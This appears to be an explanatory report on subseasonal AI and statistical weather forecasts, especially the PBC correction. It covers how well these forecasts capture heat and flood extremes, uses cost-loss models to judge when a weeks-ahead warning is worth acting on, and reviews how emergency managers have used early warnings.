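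A prediction of extreme heat was more useful as a sign of general warmth than of extreme heat itself. In the regions of the six events, at least a fifth of the extremes each model predicted 15 days ahead came true, and the chance of temperatures one standard deviation above normal was generally at least even. These rates would be lower in ordinary weeks, because the researchers chose periods when extreme heat was unusually common. Fourteen days ahead, AIFS predicted unusual warmth in Vancouver in 2021 and London in 2022 but missed the peak temperatures.

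Decancq and colleagues tested single forecasts, whereas PBC starts from an ensemble, which can show a small risk even when a single forecast misses it. Decancq and colleagues also forecast the temperature at particular hours, which is harder to predict than a weekly average.

They also found that about 11–14% of land that was extremely hot was extremely hot again 10 to 15 days later, more than twice the usual rate of roughly 5%. Persistence++ can use this pattern because recent local weather is one of its inputs. The effect is probably weaker for PBC's forecasts, which start at day 19.

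Record heat can be difficult to predict even a day ahead. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) includes a case study of London in which the observed temperature was higher than every run of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, in forecasts made both 36 and 12 hours ahead. Two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, predicted heat extremes better than the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble in every region. Statistically correcting the ECMWF ensemble usually helped much less than using the AI models. The correction improved forecasts by only 2–3% over Africa, but matched the AI models for records over South America.

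Those results concern hours and days, and a correction other than PBC, but PBC would share the problem. If no run reaches record heat, PBC starts from a count of zero whether the coming week is dangerous or ordinary, and Debias++ adds the same amount in both cases.

A model that forecasts ordinary weather well may not do as well on extremes. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) tests models on named heat waves and on less unusual temperatures. All the AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based model on the less unusual cases. For the Pacific Northwest heat wave, only AIFS predicted the highest temperature better than ECMWF's physics-based model at every range, and none of the AI models predicted the lowest temperature better.

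### From heavy rain to a river flood

A river flood depends on where rain falls, how fast it falls and how much water the ground can still absorb, so a storm that causes a flood after a wet month might do little harm after a dry one. PBC predicts a week's total rainfall and contains no information about soil, snow, dams or the shape of a river basin.

The boxes in the flood test are also very large. Each is 20° across, or about 2,200 km from north to south, and near the equator covers almost 5 million square kilometres, more than the area of India. A forecast could score well by predicting heavy rain correctly across most of a box, even if it missed the valley that flooded. The test also counts rain only from the day the flood began, although large rivers often flood from rain that fell upstream days earlier.

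River forecasters close part of this gap with another model. The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), part of the European Union's Copernicus programme, uses ECMWF's subseasonal forecasts, with more detailed forecasts for the first 15 days. According to ECMWF, these feed a river model called LISFLOOD, which calculates the average flow for each week. Forecasters then compare the result with river flows from hindcasts for the same season and range, a step similar to the routine correction for weather forecasts.

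GloFAS shows whether river flow is likely to be unusually high or low over the next five to six weeks. ECMWF describes maps for 942 major river basins and for individual stretches of river above a 1,000 km² size limit. The outlook therefore does not cover flash floods on small streams.

GloFAS also has a flood map for 11 to 30 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *Hydrological Products*. It shows where the average of all runs exceeds the level a river reaches on average once in 2, 5 or 20 years. These levels are about 5 to 50 times as rare as a rainfall week in the top 5%. A lighter colour marks rivers where the average stays below the two-year level but the chance of exceeding it is more than 20%.

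Rivers can be easier to forecast than rain, because water already in the soil, in snow or upstream may take weeks to arrive. In most European river basins, subseasonal flow forecasts are useful for three to six weeks. But a model that predicts unusually high flow well may be less accurate for rare floods. *Hapi* (2026) introduces an AI river-flow model and scores its accuracy, with 1 being perfect. Three days ahead, the model scored 0.931 for floods that happen every 1.5 years on average, but 0.724 for 100-year floods.

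Skill also differs between neighbouring rivers. *A decision-led evaluation approach for flood forecasting system developments* tested two versions of GloFAS on Bangladesh's two largest rivers over 1999 to 2018. The older version was better at predicting floods above the 90th and 95th percentiles on the Brahmaputra, but the newer version detected more such floods on the Ganges. An upgrade, or a correction such as PBC, can improve forecasts on average and still make them worse for a particular town's river.

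Rainfall forecasts alone have sometimes given enough notice of floods. Guan and colleagues cite the 2018 floods in Kenya, which seasonal forecasts failed to predict. Subseasonal rainfall forecasts gave a clear warning while there was still time to prepare. Those forecasts did not use PBC, so the case doesn't show how much PBC would add.

Combining PBC with a river model would take further work. LISFLOOD needs a sequence of rainfall maps from each run to track water downstream. PBC produces separate probabilities for each cell's weekly total, and these don't show whether heavy rain will hit several parts of a basin at once. One solution might be to run LISFLOOD on the uncorrected forecasts and apply PBC to the resulting river flows. PBC can correct any variable that has past forecasts and observations, and GloFAS already has hindcasts.

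### A better test

For heat, researchers could test PBC on summer weeks only and score the hottest three days of each week, using a measure that includes humidity and night-time temperature. They would need thresholds that matter for health, such as the temperature at which a city issues heat warnings, as well as levels reached once in 5 or 20 years.

A single city has too few extreme heat waves and floods to test the warnings. An event that occurs on average once in 20 years has less than an even chance of happening there in nine years. A thousand places would provide about 450 cases, but one heat wave can cover hundreds of them, so there would be far fewer separate events. The test would need to cover many regions and years, and count each heat wave once when judging how certain the result is.

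For floods, the forecasts should predict river flow and cover every week, including weeks without a flood. Researchers could compare PBC with GloFAS at the two-, five- and twenty-year levels, using measured flows where gauges exist. They should report how many floods each system predicted, how many false alarms it gave, and whether events given a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time.

Testing the forecasts on named disasters would make the results easier to understand. Researchers could start with the six heat events that Decancq and colleagues studied and the 2018 floods in Kenya. They should choose the events and set the alarm level before running the forecasts, and include similar weeks in which no disaster followed, as *Extreme Weather Bench* does for heat.

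Live forecasts would provide the strongest evidence. The AI Weather Quest already collects these every week, but it scores only quintiles, so a team can win without predicting rare extremes well. If ECMWF added a category for the top 5% or rarer, the competition would test PBC each season on extremes that had not yet happened when the forecasts were submitted.

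## When is a warning weeks ahead worth acting on?

A warning is worth acting on when the chance of the event is higher than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 usually change the estimated chance only a little, so they mostly justify steps that are cheap or easy to undo. A weak forecast can save money even if most of the actions it prompts turn out to be unnecessary.

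### The cost-loss model

In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson traces the standard model of whether to act on a warning to a 1922 paper by the meteorologist Anders Ångström. In this model, protection costs $C$ whether or not the event happens, and without protection the event causes a loss $L$.

| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | $C$ | $C$ |
| Do not protect | $L$ | 0 |

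If the chance of the event is $p$, going unprotected costs $pL$ on average. Protection is cheaper when $C$ is less than $pL$, which means when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The user should therefore act when the chance of the event exceeds $C/L$. Someone who can spend $1,000 to avoid a $20,000 loss should act at any chance above 5%. If the same $1,000 avoids only a $2,000 loss, the chance has to exceed 50%. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the rule to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier and notes that it gives the lowest cost over many similar decisions.

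Real cost-loss ratios can be very low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These users should act even when the event is unlikely, so they need the probability itself. Carter assumes that a forecaster who can only say yes or no will predict an event when its chance exceeds 50%, which suits only users whose ratio is about one half. In 1960, Nelson and Winter concluded in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions* that forecasters could make their forecasts more valuable, without any gain in skill, by presenting what they know in a better form.

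### From a skill score to probabilities

The Brier skill score (BSS) can tell a planner roughly how far the forecast probabilities will move. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, set out the standard way to split a forecast's average squared error into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + o(1-o)$$

Here $o$ is the usual frequency of the event. The reliability term measures how far the forecast probabilities are from how often the event happens. It is zero if the event happens 30% of the time when the forecast gives it a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability. The resolution term measures how much the event's actual frequency varies from one forecast probability to another.

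When the forecasts are reliable, the actual frequencies equal the stated probabilities, so resolution is simply the variance of the forecast probability $p$. Climatology always forecasts $o$, which gives it a score of $o(1-o)$. Dividing one score by the other and subtracting from 1 leaves

$$\text{BSS} = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{o(1-o)}$$

A low score therefore means the probabilities stay close to the usual frequency. Their typical distance from it is the square root of their variance, so doubling the score increases that distance by only about 41%.

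For very warm weeks, Guan and colleagues found scores of 0.07 for debiased ECMWF and about 0.11 for PBC. If both forecasts were reliable, these scores would mean that their probabilities typically differed from the usual 5% by only about 6 and 7 percentage points.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An agency wants to protect a depot from flooding in very wet weeks, which make up 20% of weeks in the rainy season. Protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 40, so the trigger is 25%. The forecast gives a 30% chance on a third of occasions and 15% on the rest, and it is reliable. The variance is

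$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.30-0.20)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.15-0.20)^2 = 0.005$$

and the BSS is 0.005/0.16, or about 0.03.

Over 30 occasions, the agency would typically act ten times. Three of those weeks would be very wet, and seven would be false alarms. The other 20 weeks would bring three more very wet weeks, with no protection in place. The total cost would be 220, compared with 240 if the agency never acted. The average costs per occasion are:

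| Strategy | Protection | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Always act | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act when the forecast gives 30% | 3.33 | 4 | 7.33 |
| Perfect foresight | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The forecast saves 8%, although it misses half of the very wet weeks and seven in ten of its alarms are false. ECMWF measures a forecast's value on a scale where 0 is the best result possible from climatology alone and 1 is perfect foresight. This forecast scores 0.11 on that scale, because it saves 0.67 of the 6 that perfect foresight would save.

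### Who gains from the same forecast?

The saving depends on the cost of protection. With the same forecast and the same loss of 40, the results are:

| Cost of acting | $C/L$ | Cost without the forecast | Cost with the forecast | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 4 (always act) | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.175 | 7 (always act) | 6.33 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 8 (either) | 6.67 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 8 (never act) | 7.33 | 8% |
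| 12 | 0.30 | 8 (never act) | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 8 (never act) | 8 | 0 |

At a ratio of 0.50, the forecast doesn't change the agency's decision, because it never gives a chance above 30%. At 0.10, protection is so cheap that the agency should buy it every time, whatever the forecast. Only users with ratios between 0.15 and 0.30 gain from the forecast, and they gain most when their ratio equals the event's usual frequency.

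Richardson derives this peak for forecasts in general, and it also appears in the value curves in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026). In that paper's tests of unusually warm and cold temperatures, the ensemble's value shifted towards users with lower ratios from day 7 onwards. At longer range, forecast probabilities are rarely high enough to justify an expensive step.

This is why weak signals suit cheap steps, and how cheap they must be depends on how rare the event is. Suppose a forecast of top-5% wet weeks gives the same odds as the earlier heat example, a 26% chance on one occasion in ten and about 3% on the others. It would help users whose ratio of cost to preventable loss lies between those two figures. An agency could use it to justify checking pumps or changing staff leave, but hardly an evacuation, unless the evacuation cost less than about a quarter of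 the loss it prevented.

The BSS hides these differences because, as Richardson explains, it equals the overall value to a group of users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, many of whom may gain nothing. In the depot example, the whole group would get 3% of the savings that perfect forecasts would bring, while users with a ratio of 0.20 would get 21%. Richardson's own example is a forecast, five days ahead, of heavy rain that fell on 2% of occasions. Its BSS was only 0.06, but the users it suited best got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. Nobody should expect 60% from week 3 forecasts, which are much weaker, but a low BSS alone is not a reason to dismiss them.

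### When the probabilities are wrong

All these savings depend on reliable forecasts. Suppose very wet weeks are equally likely whatever the forecast. The agency still pays for protection a third of the time, and its average cost rises to 8.67, 0.67 more than if it had ignored the forecast. That loss equals what the agency would save if a signal of the same size were real. The BSS in this case is −0.03.

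A correction such as PBC can therefore help by preventing actions as well as prompting them. In the earlier example of the town in July, PBC lowered the chance of a very warm week from 40% to 31.5%. A user with a trigger of 35% would have spent money acting on the raw forecast but not on the corrected one.

Higher average skill does not guarantee better decisions for every user. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with an AI model, ArchesWeatherGen, on simulated decisions in Europe about frost, heat and wind power. For heat, they varied the dangerous temperature from 30 to 38 °C and the relative costs of missed and unnecessary protection. The model that led to better decisions could change even between similar tasks. They had to invent the costs because they found no usable published figures for any weather decision.

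Raeth and Ludwig also compare the cost a user would expect from the forecast with the actual cost. The depot agency would expect to pay 7.33 per occasion. If it instead paid an average of 8.67 over enough occasions to rule out bad luck, there would be a problem with the forecast. An agency choosing between PBC and debiased ECMWF could run this check on past forecasts, using its own trigger.

### Partial protection

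Sandbags rarely prevent all the damage. Richardson shows that the rule still holds if $L$ counts only the loss that acting can prevent. If protection prevents 25 of the 40 in losses, the trigger rises from 25% to 40%, and the agency should never act on this forecast. Protection has to prevent at least 33 of the 40 for a 30% warning to be worth the cost. Slightly misjudging how well a measure works can therefore matter more than a gain in forecast skill.

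### Fear of a large loss

The basic model minimises average cost, but an agency may care more about avoiding a disaster it can't afford. Richardson thinks most users are probably risk-averse and should act at a lower probability than $C/L$. Carter likewise notes that an operator with limited capital will generally take protective action more often than it would under the long-run rule.

The forecast is worth more to such an agency than an 8% saving. Assuming the weeks are independent, if the agency never acts, it has a 32% chance of being unprotected in a very wet week on three or more of ten occasions. Acting on the 30% warnings reduces that chance to 7%.

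Managers can find their trigger without putting a price on human life. Richardson suggests asking them to choose, hypothetically, between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. For example, would they rather pay for protection now or accept a 10% chance of an unprotected flood? Their trigger is the chance at which they have no preference between the two.

### False alarms and lost trust

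In the basic model, a false alarm costs only the money spent on protection. If it also costs $D$ in lost trust, because people respond less to the next warning, Richardson's more general formula gives a trigger of

$$p = \frac{C + D}{L + D}$$

For the depot agency, a $D$ of 2 raises the trigger to 29%, so the 30% warning is still worth acting on. A $D$ of 3 raises it to just over 30%, so the forecast loses all its value. An agency therefore needs a higher probability to issue a public warning than to make preparations that nobody outside it notices.

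Runs of false alarms are also likely when the forecast is working as it should. If each warning has a 30% chance of being right, the agency's first three actions will all be false alarms about one time in three. After ten actions, there is a 38% chance that it has spent more than it has saved. Officials who judge the forecast by its first season may abandon a good one, so the agency should tell them in advance how many false alarms to expect.

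An agency should not judge a trigger by how many disasters it catches. *Common Verification Methods* points out that forecasters can always miss fewer extremes by predicting them more often, but the extra false alarms make the forecast less useful.

### A budget for one action a year

An agency that can afford to act only once a season should not act on the first forecast with a probability above $C/L$. With weekly forecasts, the depot agency would wait only three weeks on average for its first 30% warning. Acting on it would save 2 on average, since the expected loss is 12 and protection costs 10.

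Suppose the forecast occasionally gives a 50% chance, and acting on that would save 10. If there is more than a 20% chance of such a forecast later in the season, the agency should wait rather than act on the 30% warning. That chance falls as the season goes on, so the trigger should start high and move down towards 25%.

### Waiting for a better forecast

Instead of acting three weeks ahead, planners can often wait until five days ahead, when the forecast is much better. Suppose that after a three-week forecast gives a 30% chance, the five-day forecast will give an 80% chance one time in three and a 5% chance otherwise. These average 30%, as they must if both forecasts are reliable.

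If the agency can still protect the depot for 10 at that point, waiting costs 4.67 on average, less than half the cost of acting immediately. Waiting is cheaper until late protection costs more than 26. Early action makes sense mainly for steps that take weeks to complete, or that become much more expensive or impossible once others need the same pumps.

A cheap first step can keep the later choice open. Suppose that no pumps will be available at short notice unless the agency reserves them now for a fee of 4. After a 30% warning, its options are:

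| Choice three weeks ahead | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 |
| Protect the depot fully | 10 |
| Reserve pumps, then decide on the five-day forecast | 8.67 |

After a 15% forecast, reserving would cost 7.07 on average and doing nothing would cost 6, so the agency should not reserve. The week 3 forecast is too weak to show whether a flood is coming, but the agency can use it to decide when the reservation is worth its fee. This two-step plan lowers the average cost over all occasions to 6.89, a saving of 14% compared with 8% for full protection three weeks ahead, and the saving would be larger if the fee were refundable.

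### Choosing the trigger in advance

Before the season begins, an agency should write down what will trigger action, specifying the event, the area, the forecast, the probability and the action. Otherwise, officials have to argue about whether a 30% chance is high enough to act on while the time to prepare runs out, and they may give more weight to the last false alarm than to the last flood.

The agency can set its trigger by starting from $C/L$ and adjusting for partial protection, risk, trust and the budget. It should then apply the trigger to past forecasts to count how often it would have acted and how many of those actions would have been false alarms. With PBC, each past forecast should use only the data available when it was issued, as in the researchers' tests.

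Trying many triggers and keeping the one with the best past record makes the forecast look better than it is. Published value curves often have this problem. For example, *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) selects the best threshold for each cost-loss ratio after the fact, and warns that the result is the maximum potential value rather than what a user with a fixed threshold would have gained. An agency can get a fairer estimate by choosing the trigger using data from some years and testing it on others.

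Very low triggers need large ensembles. With 101 runs, a 3% chance is about three runs, so one run more or less could decide whether the agency acts. In an idealised study, Richardson found that increasing an ensemble beyond 50 runs mainly helped users with low ratios when the event was rare. For an event that occurs 1% of the time, several hundred runs could still help.

A hospital and a road department may face very different costs in the same storm, so one trigger probability will not suit everyone. A weather service that issues only a yes-or-no warning in effect chooses the trigger for both. If it publishes the probability, each can apply its own trigger.

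### Forecasts of opportunity

Forecasters use the term "forecasts of opportunity" for times when they know in advance that skill should be higher, such as certain phases of the Madden–Julian oscillation. Mouatadid and colleagues analysed the conditions that favour ABC partly to identify these times.

The same overall skill can be much more useful when it is concentrated in this way. Suppose that the depot forecast gives the usual 20% chance on three quarters of occasions. On the remaining quarter, it gives 40% a third of the time and 10% otherwise. The variance is again 0.005 and the BSS is still 0.03, but the decisions are different:

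| | Skill spread over all occasions | Skill concentrated in a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 30% | 40% |
| How often the agency acts | 1 occasion in 3 | 1 occasion in 12 |
| False alarms | 70% of actions | 60% of actions |
| Saving per occasion | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Saving per action | 2 | 6 |

The total saving is slightly smaller, but each action saves three times as much. This suits an agency that can act only rarely or that worries about false alarms. It also makes the forecast useful for more expensive steps, with ratios up to 0.40.

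If the forecast already accounts for the favourable conditions, the planner needs no separate signal, because the probability moves further from 20% when those conditions occur. PBC does not account for them, so checking for them separately might help, provided that the higher skill also appears in years that researchers did not use to choose the conditions.

A forecast of opportunity can indicate a lower risk than usual as well as a higher one. On two thirds of the favourable occasions in the example, the chance of a very wet week falls to 10%, half the usual figure. The agency could use that week to service its pumps or let staff take leave.

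## What can emergency managers do with weeks of warning?

Emergency managers can use forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 to start preparations that take a long time or cost little. Evacuations and public alarms should wait for the much better forecasts available in the last few days before an event. Most of the measured benefits of early action come from those shorter forecasts. There is no public record of an emergency agency using PBC.

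### Ready, set, go

The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre and the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University developed "ready, set, go", a scheme for preparing in stages. In *Forecasting for humanity*, Lynagh, Robertson and Singh describe how it might work for a flood. When a seasonal outlook points to more rain than usual, aid workers train volunteers and get the local warning system running. When a subseasonal forecast predicts heavy rain, they warn the community and monitor river levels. The last stage begins when an ordinary weather forecast shows the storm approaching.

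White, Carlsen and colleagues (2017), in *Potential applications of subseasonal-to-seasonal (S2S) predictions*, give examples for other sectors too. More than 30 days ahead, managers can start monitoring forecasts and update their contingency plans. Between 10 and 30 days ahead, they can begin preparations, update community warnings and change water allocations. Evacuations and aid deliveries belong to the last ten days. The table combines these examples with other common steps:

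| Notice | Forecast available | Floods | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A season | Odds for one to three months | Train volunteers, update plans, test the warning system | List people at risk, choose cooling centres |
| Two to four weeks | Odds for weekly averages | Monitor rivers, clear drains, move relief stocks, reserve boats | Adjust staff leave, postpone power-plant maintenance |
| A week | Forecasts for single days | Lower reservoirs, prepare cash payments | Call in extra staff, move outdoor work and school events |
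| A day or two | Detailed local forecasts | Evacuate, distribute aid | Open cooling centres, check on people at risk |

The manager can stop after any stage. If the odds for a week return to normal in the next forecast, the manager will have spent only staff time and perhaps a booking fee.

Lynagh and colleagues write that an aid worker warned of a flood three weeks ahead will have recovery supplies in place before the storm, whereas the supplies will probably arrive several weeks after it if the warning comes only several days ahead. They treat both warnings as equally reliable, which somewhat favors the longer forecast. In practice, most week 3 warnings of very wet weeks would be false alarms. Moving supplies on such a warning makes sense if they will keep until the next flood, or if another district can use them.

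Early notice can also protect aid projects already running. During Ethiopia's 2015 drought, aid groups had to change their programmes as families ran short of food. Lynagh and colleagues argue that better foresight would let aid groups make such changes sooner.

### Which steps need more than two weeks?

A week 3 forecast nominally gives 18 days' notice. If a weather service issues it on a Thursday and managers discuss it the following Monday, they have two weeks, or ten working days, before the target week begins. A week 4 forecast leaves 15 working days.

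Weeks of warning help only with work that takes weeks. Suppose a city has to clear 3,000 storm drains and its crews can clear 200 a day. The job takes 15 working days, or three weeks, so the crews would have to start based on the forecast for week 4. Shipping supplies from abroad and hiring temporary staff also tend to take weeks. Opening a cooling centre that already has its equipment takes only a day, so the city loses nothing by waiting for a shorter-range forecast.

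Managers can sort their own plans in the same way by writing down how many working days each step takes. Steps that take less than a week can wait for a better forecast. For the rest, managers need to decide whether to act on an uncertain forecast or do the work every year before the season starts. Because clearing drains is cheap compared with flood damage, many cities should probably do it every year and use the subseasonal forecast only to decide which districts to clear first.

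### Preparing for heat

In *New research highlights applications for 'sub-seasonal forecasts'*, Gawthrop quotes Hannah Nissan, then a researcher at IRI, who called heat waves "a great test case" for warnings at this range. Nissan reasoned that many precautions against heat are cheap and harmless if the heat never comes, which makes early action easier to justify.

Three weeks' notice helps most with staffing and electricity supply. Hospitals often set their rosters several weeks ahead, so when a warning comes five days before a heat wave, some nurses are already on holiday. If the forecast shows higher odds of a heat wave in week 4, a hospital can ask for volunteers to move their leave, then restore the original dates if the odds fall. A power company can postpone maintenance that hasn't started, but once engineers have taken a plant apart, it may need weeks to return to service.

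With weeks of warning, a city can prepare its cooling centres by testing the air conditioning and backup generators and finding people to run them. It should use the short-range forecast to decide when to open them, because PBC's weekly averages don't show which days will be dangerous. Employers can move heavy outdoor work to the early morning with a few days' notice, and schools can do the same with a sports day, but rescheduling a public examination takes longer.

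Checking on people at risk takes the most preparation and should happen last. A city needs months to find out who lives alone, who has no air conditioning and who depends on electric medical equipment. But the phone calls and visits should come in the day or two before the heat. Calling three weeks early would worry people about a week that will probably be normal, without telling them what to do.

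Most existing heat plans use forecasts of a few days. The best-known evaluation is of the heat action plan that Ahmedabad, in western India, introduced in 2013, which used forecasts up to about a week ahead. Jeremy Hess and colleagues compared summer deaths before and after the plan began and estimated that it prevented about 1,190 deaths a year. The result shows that warnings can save lives when a city has trained its health workers and told people what to do, but not what another two weeks of warning would add.

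*Heat early warning systems in a warming world* (Pereira Marghidan, 2026) cites a World Meteorological Organization estimate that expanding heat warning systems worldwide could save nearly 100,000 lives a year. The estimate covers warning systems in general, and much of the gain would come from places that have none now. Those places would benefit more from a reliable three-day warning than from PBC.

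Britain's 2018 cold wave, known as the "Beast from the East", gives a better idea of what longer notice might look like in health care. *Advances in the application and utility of subseasonal-to-seasonal predictions* (White, Domeisen and colleagues, 2021) includes it among 12 case studies. The cold wave first peaked on 28 February. A statistical model of deaths and temperature attributed more than 300 deaths a day to the cold, and an estimated 9,568 during March.

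From 5 February, 23 days before the cold peaked, ECMWF's forecasts showed fairly high odds of stationary high pressure over Scandinavia or Greenland, which usually brings cold air to Britain. Its temperature forecasts turned clearly cold only after 13 February, 15 days before the peak. A health service could have reviewed its staffing on the first signal and called in extra staff on the second.

The researchers already knew that this event had happened, and one case doesn't show how often the same signal led to nothing. PBC corrects pressure as well as temperature, so a forecaster could look for similar signals in its output. But PBC gives separate odds for each grid cell, and the forecaster would have to judge from a map whether the odds formed a pattern.

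### Preparing for floods

Dam operators can make room for a flood by releasing water, but if the flood doesn't come, farms and cities have lost that water. Suppose a dam has to release 50 million cubic metres. If the river below can safely carry an extra 100 cubic metres a second, the release takes about six days, and the operator can wait for a short-range forecast. If the river can safely carry only an extra 30 cubic metres a second, the release takes about 19 days. The operator would have to start based on the week 4 forecast, perhaps with a small release that ordinary rain would soon replace.

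Boats are quick to move but hard to find once several districts want them, so a manager can use the early forecast to reserve them and the later one to place them. Cash payments can likewise be prepared after the early forecast and sent after the later one. Sending money to a phone takes minutes, but someone first has to decide who qualifies, check the phone numbers and make sure the payment company has enough funds.

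In 2008, the Red Cross used a seasonal forecast to test moving supplies early in West Africa. Youcef Ait-Chellouche, its disaster manager for the region, received an outlook for extreme rainfall and launched an emergency appeal. It was the first Red Cross appeal based on a seasonal forecast, according to *Climate Forecasts Improve Humanitarian Decision Making in West Africa*. The organisation also trained extra volunteers and response teams and placed them across the region.

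*Climate forecasts in disaster management*, by Braman, van Aalst and colleagues, reports that relief supplies then reached flood victims within days, compared with weeks in earlier years. The evidence comes partly from interviews with disaster managers, and Ait-Chellouche co-wrote the paper, so it is weaker than a comparison with a region that had not prepared. It also mostly shows the value of having supplies nearby. They would have arrived just as fast if the Red Cross had put them there without a forecast, although it might not have raised the money without one.

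Liz Stephens, a flood researcher who works with the Red Cross, was concerned that aid agencies had used seasonal rainfall forecasts incorrectly to prepare for floods, according to a case study for REF, the UK's assessment of university research. A season's total rainfall is an unreliable guide to flooding, because rivers can carry away steady rain in a wet season and a single storm can cause disaster in a dry one. A forecast of one week's rainfall is more useful for anticipating floods, but it doesn't predict river levels.

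### Money released before the disaster

Aid agencies use "anticipatory action" to mean help released on a forecast, under rules agreed in advance. Red Cross societies mainly do this through Early Action Protocols (Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, 2026). Each protocol sets an amount of money, what it will pay for and the forecast or river level that releases it. Funding also covers some preparation before the trigger is reached, such as training and stocks. The Climate Centre first introduced the approach in Uganda more than ten years ago.

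A presentation by ECMWF describes a two-stage warning system for floods on the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh. The EU's flood system, GloFAS, gives the first signal up to 15 days ahead, and agencies begin to prepare. Bangladesh's Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre gives the second three days ahead. After a forecast on 4 July 2020, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund released $5.2 million. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies also released 234,803 Swiss francs.

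Some of the UN money went to households as cash, about $53 each, sent to their phones before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and three other economists compared recipients with similar households that did not get it. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets. This is much stronger evidence than the interviews from West Africa, but the money arrived only days before a flood that was already likely.

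| Programme | Notice from the forecast | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Heat action plan, Ahmedabad | About a week | An estimated 1,190 fewer deaths a year |
| Cash before floods, Bangladesh, 2020 | 15 days to prepare, 3 days to act | Recipients 36% less likely to go a day without food |
| Relief supplies, West Africa, 2008 | A season | Managers reported delivery in days rather than weeks |

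None of these programmes ran on a forecast for weeks 3 or 4. The first stage in Bangladesh came closest, and PBC might fit at a similar stage. An agency could use raised odds for week 4 to update its list of recipients and test the payment system, then keep the existing triggers for releasing the money. A false alarm would take up some staff time, but the updated list would still be useful for the next flood.

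These steps fit the advice in a policy brief from the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre to choose actions that are useful across a range of possible events. Checking a hospital's generator, for example, helps before a heat wave, a flood or an ice storm. The brief also warns that triggers may rest on outdated assumptions about where vulnerable people live, which PBC can't correct. If thousands of families have moved onto a flood plain since the agency drew up its plan, the agency will send help to the wrong villages even with a better rainfall forecast.

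### Would PBC have warned Texas in 2021?

Three winter storms hit Texas in February 2021 and caused the worst failure of energy infrastructure in the state's history. At least 246 people died, and the state ran short of food, water, heat and electricity. In MIT's announcement, Winn suggests that with more time, officials could have reduced the damage, for example by sending more trucks of natural gas to the affected areas. Lapointe adds that utilities could have reinforced their equipment and warned customers.

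Trucks could have kept some hospitals and shelters warm, but they could not have saved the grid. As a rough estimate, one tanker of liquefied natural gas would run a 500-megawatt power plant for about 15 minutes. Federal investigators found that frozen equipment was the largest cause of the power-plant failures, followed by fuel problems. Properly protecting plants and gas wells against cold takes months, so a three-week forecast would have come too late. Regulators had recommended that work ten years earlier, after a similar freeze in 2011.

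Three weeks would have been enough for smaller steps. Plant owners could have put temporary covers and heaters on exposed pipes and sensors, filled their backup fuel tanks and postponed maintenance. Cities could have found generators for water pumps. Officials could also have made sure that gas facilities were on the list of essential electricity customers, which required paperwork but no construction. Some were missing from it, so the blackouts cut their power and further reduced the gas supply to power plants.

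The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, alerted power companies to extreme cold on 8 February, a week before the main blackouts began. Two more weeks of warning would have helped only if companies had acted on a less certain forecast than the one they already had.

Nobody has shown that PBC would have given those two weeks. Guan and colleagues tested it over 2016 to 2024, a period that includes the storms, but they report no result for Texas in 2021. Their evidence on extreme cold is a small positive skill averaged over the whole world and a successful forecast of the December 2025 cold outbreak in the eastern United States.

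Researchers could settle the question with the released code and free data. They could check the forecasts for the week that began on Friday, 12 February 2021, which included the coldest days and is one of the test weeks. The week 4 forecast dates from 18 January and the week 3 forecast from 25 January. They should also check every other winter week in which PBC gave Texas equally high odds of extreme cold. If PBC gave a 15% chance in late January, that would be three times the usual 5%, but about six in seven such warnings should still be false alarms. Odds like these would justify the paperwork and the fuel deliveries, but probably not closing schools or telling millions of people to prepare for blackouts.

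### How the forecast would reach a manager

Few emergency offices have the staff to run PBC or check its input data, so in practice a weather service would run it and send out maps or a bulletin. For each district, a manager needs the chance of the event, the usual chance, and the temperature or rainfall that counts as the event. It also helps to know how the chance has changed since the last forecast and how often the event happened after past forecasts with the same odds.

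The December 2025 cold outbreak shows how such bulletins would follow one another. The week 4 forecast for the week beginning 15 December came out on 20 November, and the week 3 forecast came out on 27 November. Ordinary forecasts began covering the first days of that week around 5 December. A manager could have started the slow steps before the end of November, then decided a week and a half later whether to continue.

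MIT Climate notes that the media publicised the forecast widely before the cold arrived. Guan and colleagues cite a *New York Post* story from 1 December, 11 days after the forecast. The newspaper wrote in its headline that the Northeast was "set to be blasted", without mentioning that the forecast gave only odds. The cold came, so the headline looked right. But the next such forecast could be just as sound and still miss, and readers would be unable to tell whether the method was at fault.

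Kenya's weather service is the only known user so far. Judah Cohen told Lapointe that it was already experimenting with PBC to improve its monsoon forecasts. It is a good place for a trial because its staff have worked with subseasonal forecasts for years. For example, Mary Kilavi of the Kenya Meteorological Department led a study of how predictable the country's 2018 floods were. But more work is needed to turn an experiment at a weather service into a forecast that a county disaster office uses to move supplies.

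### Wording a probability for a large area

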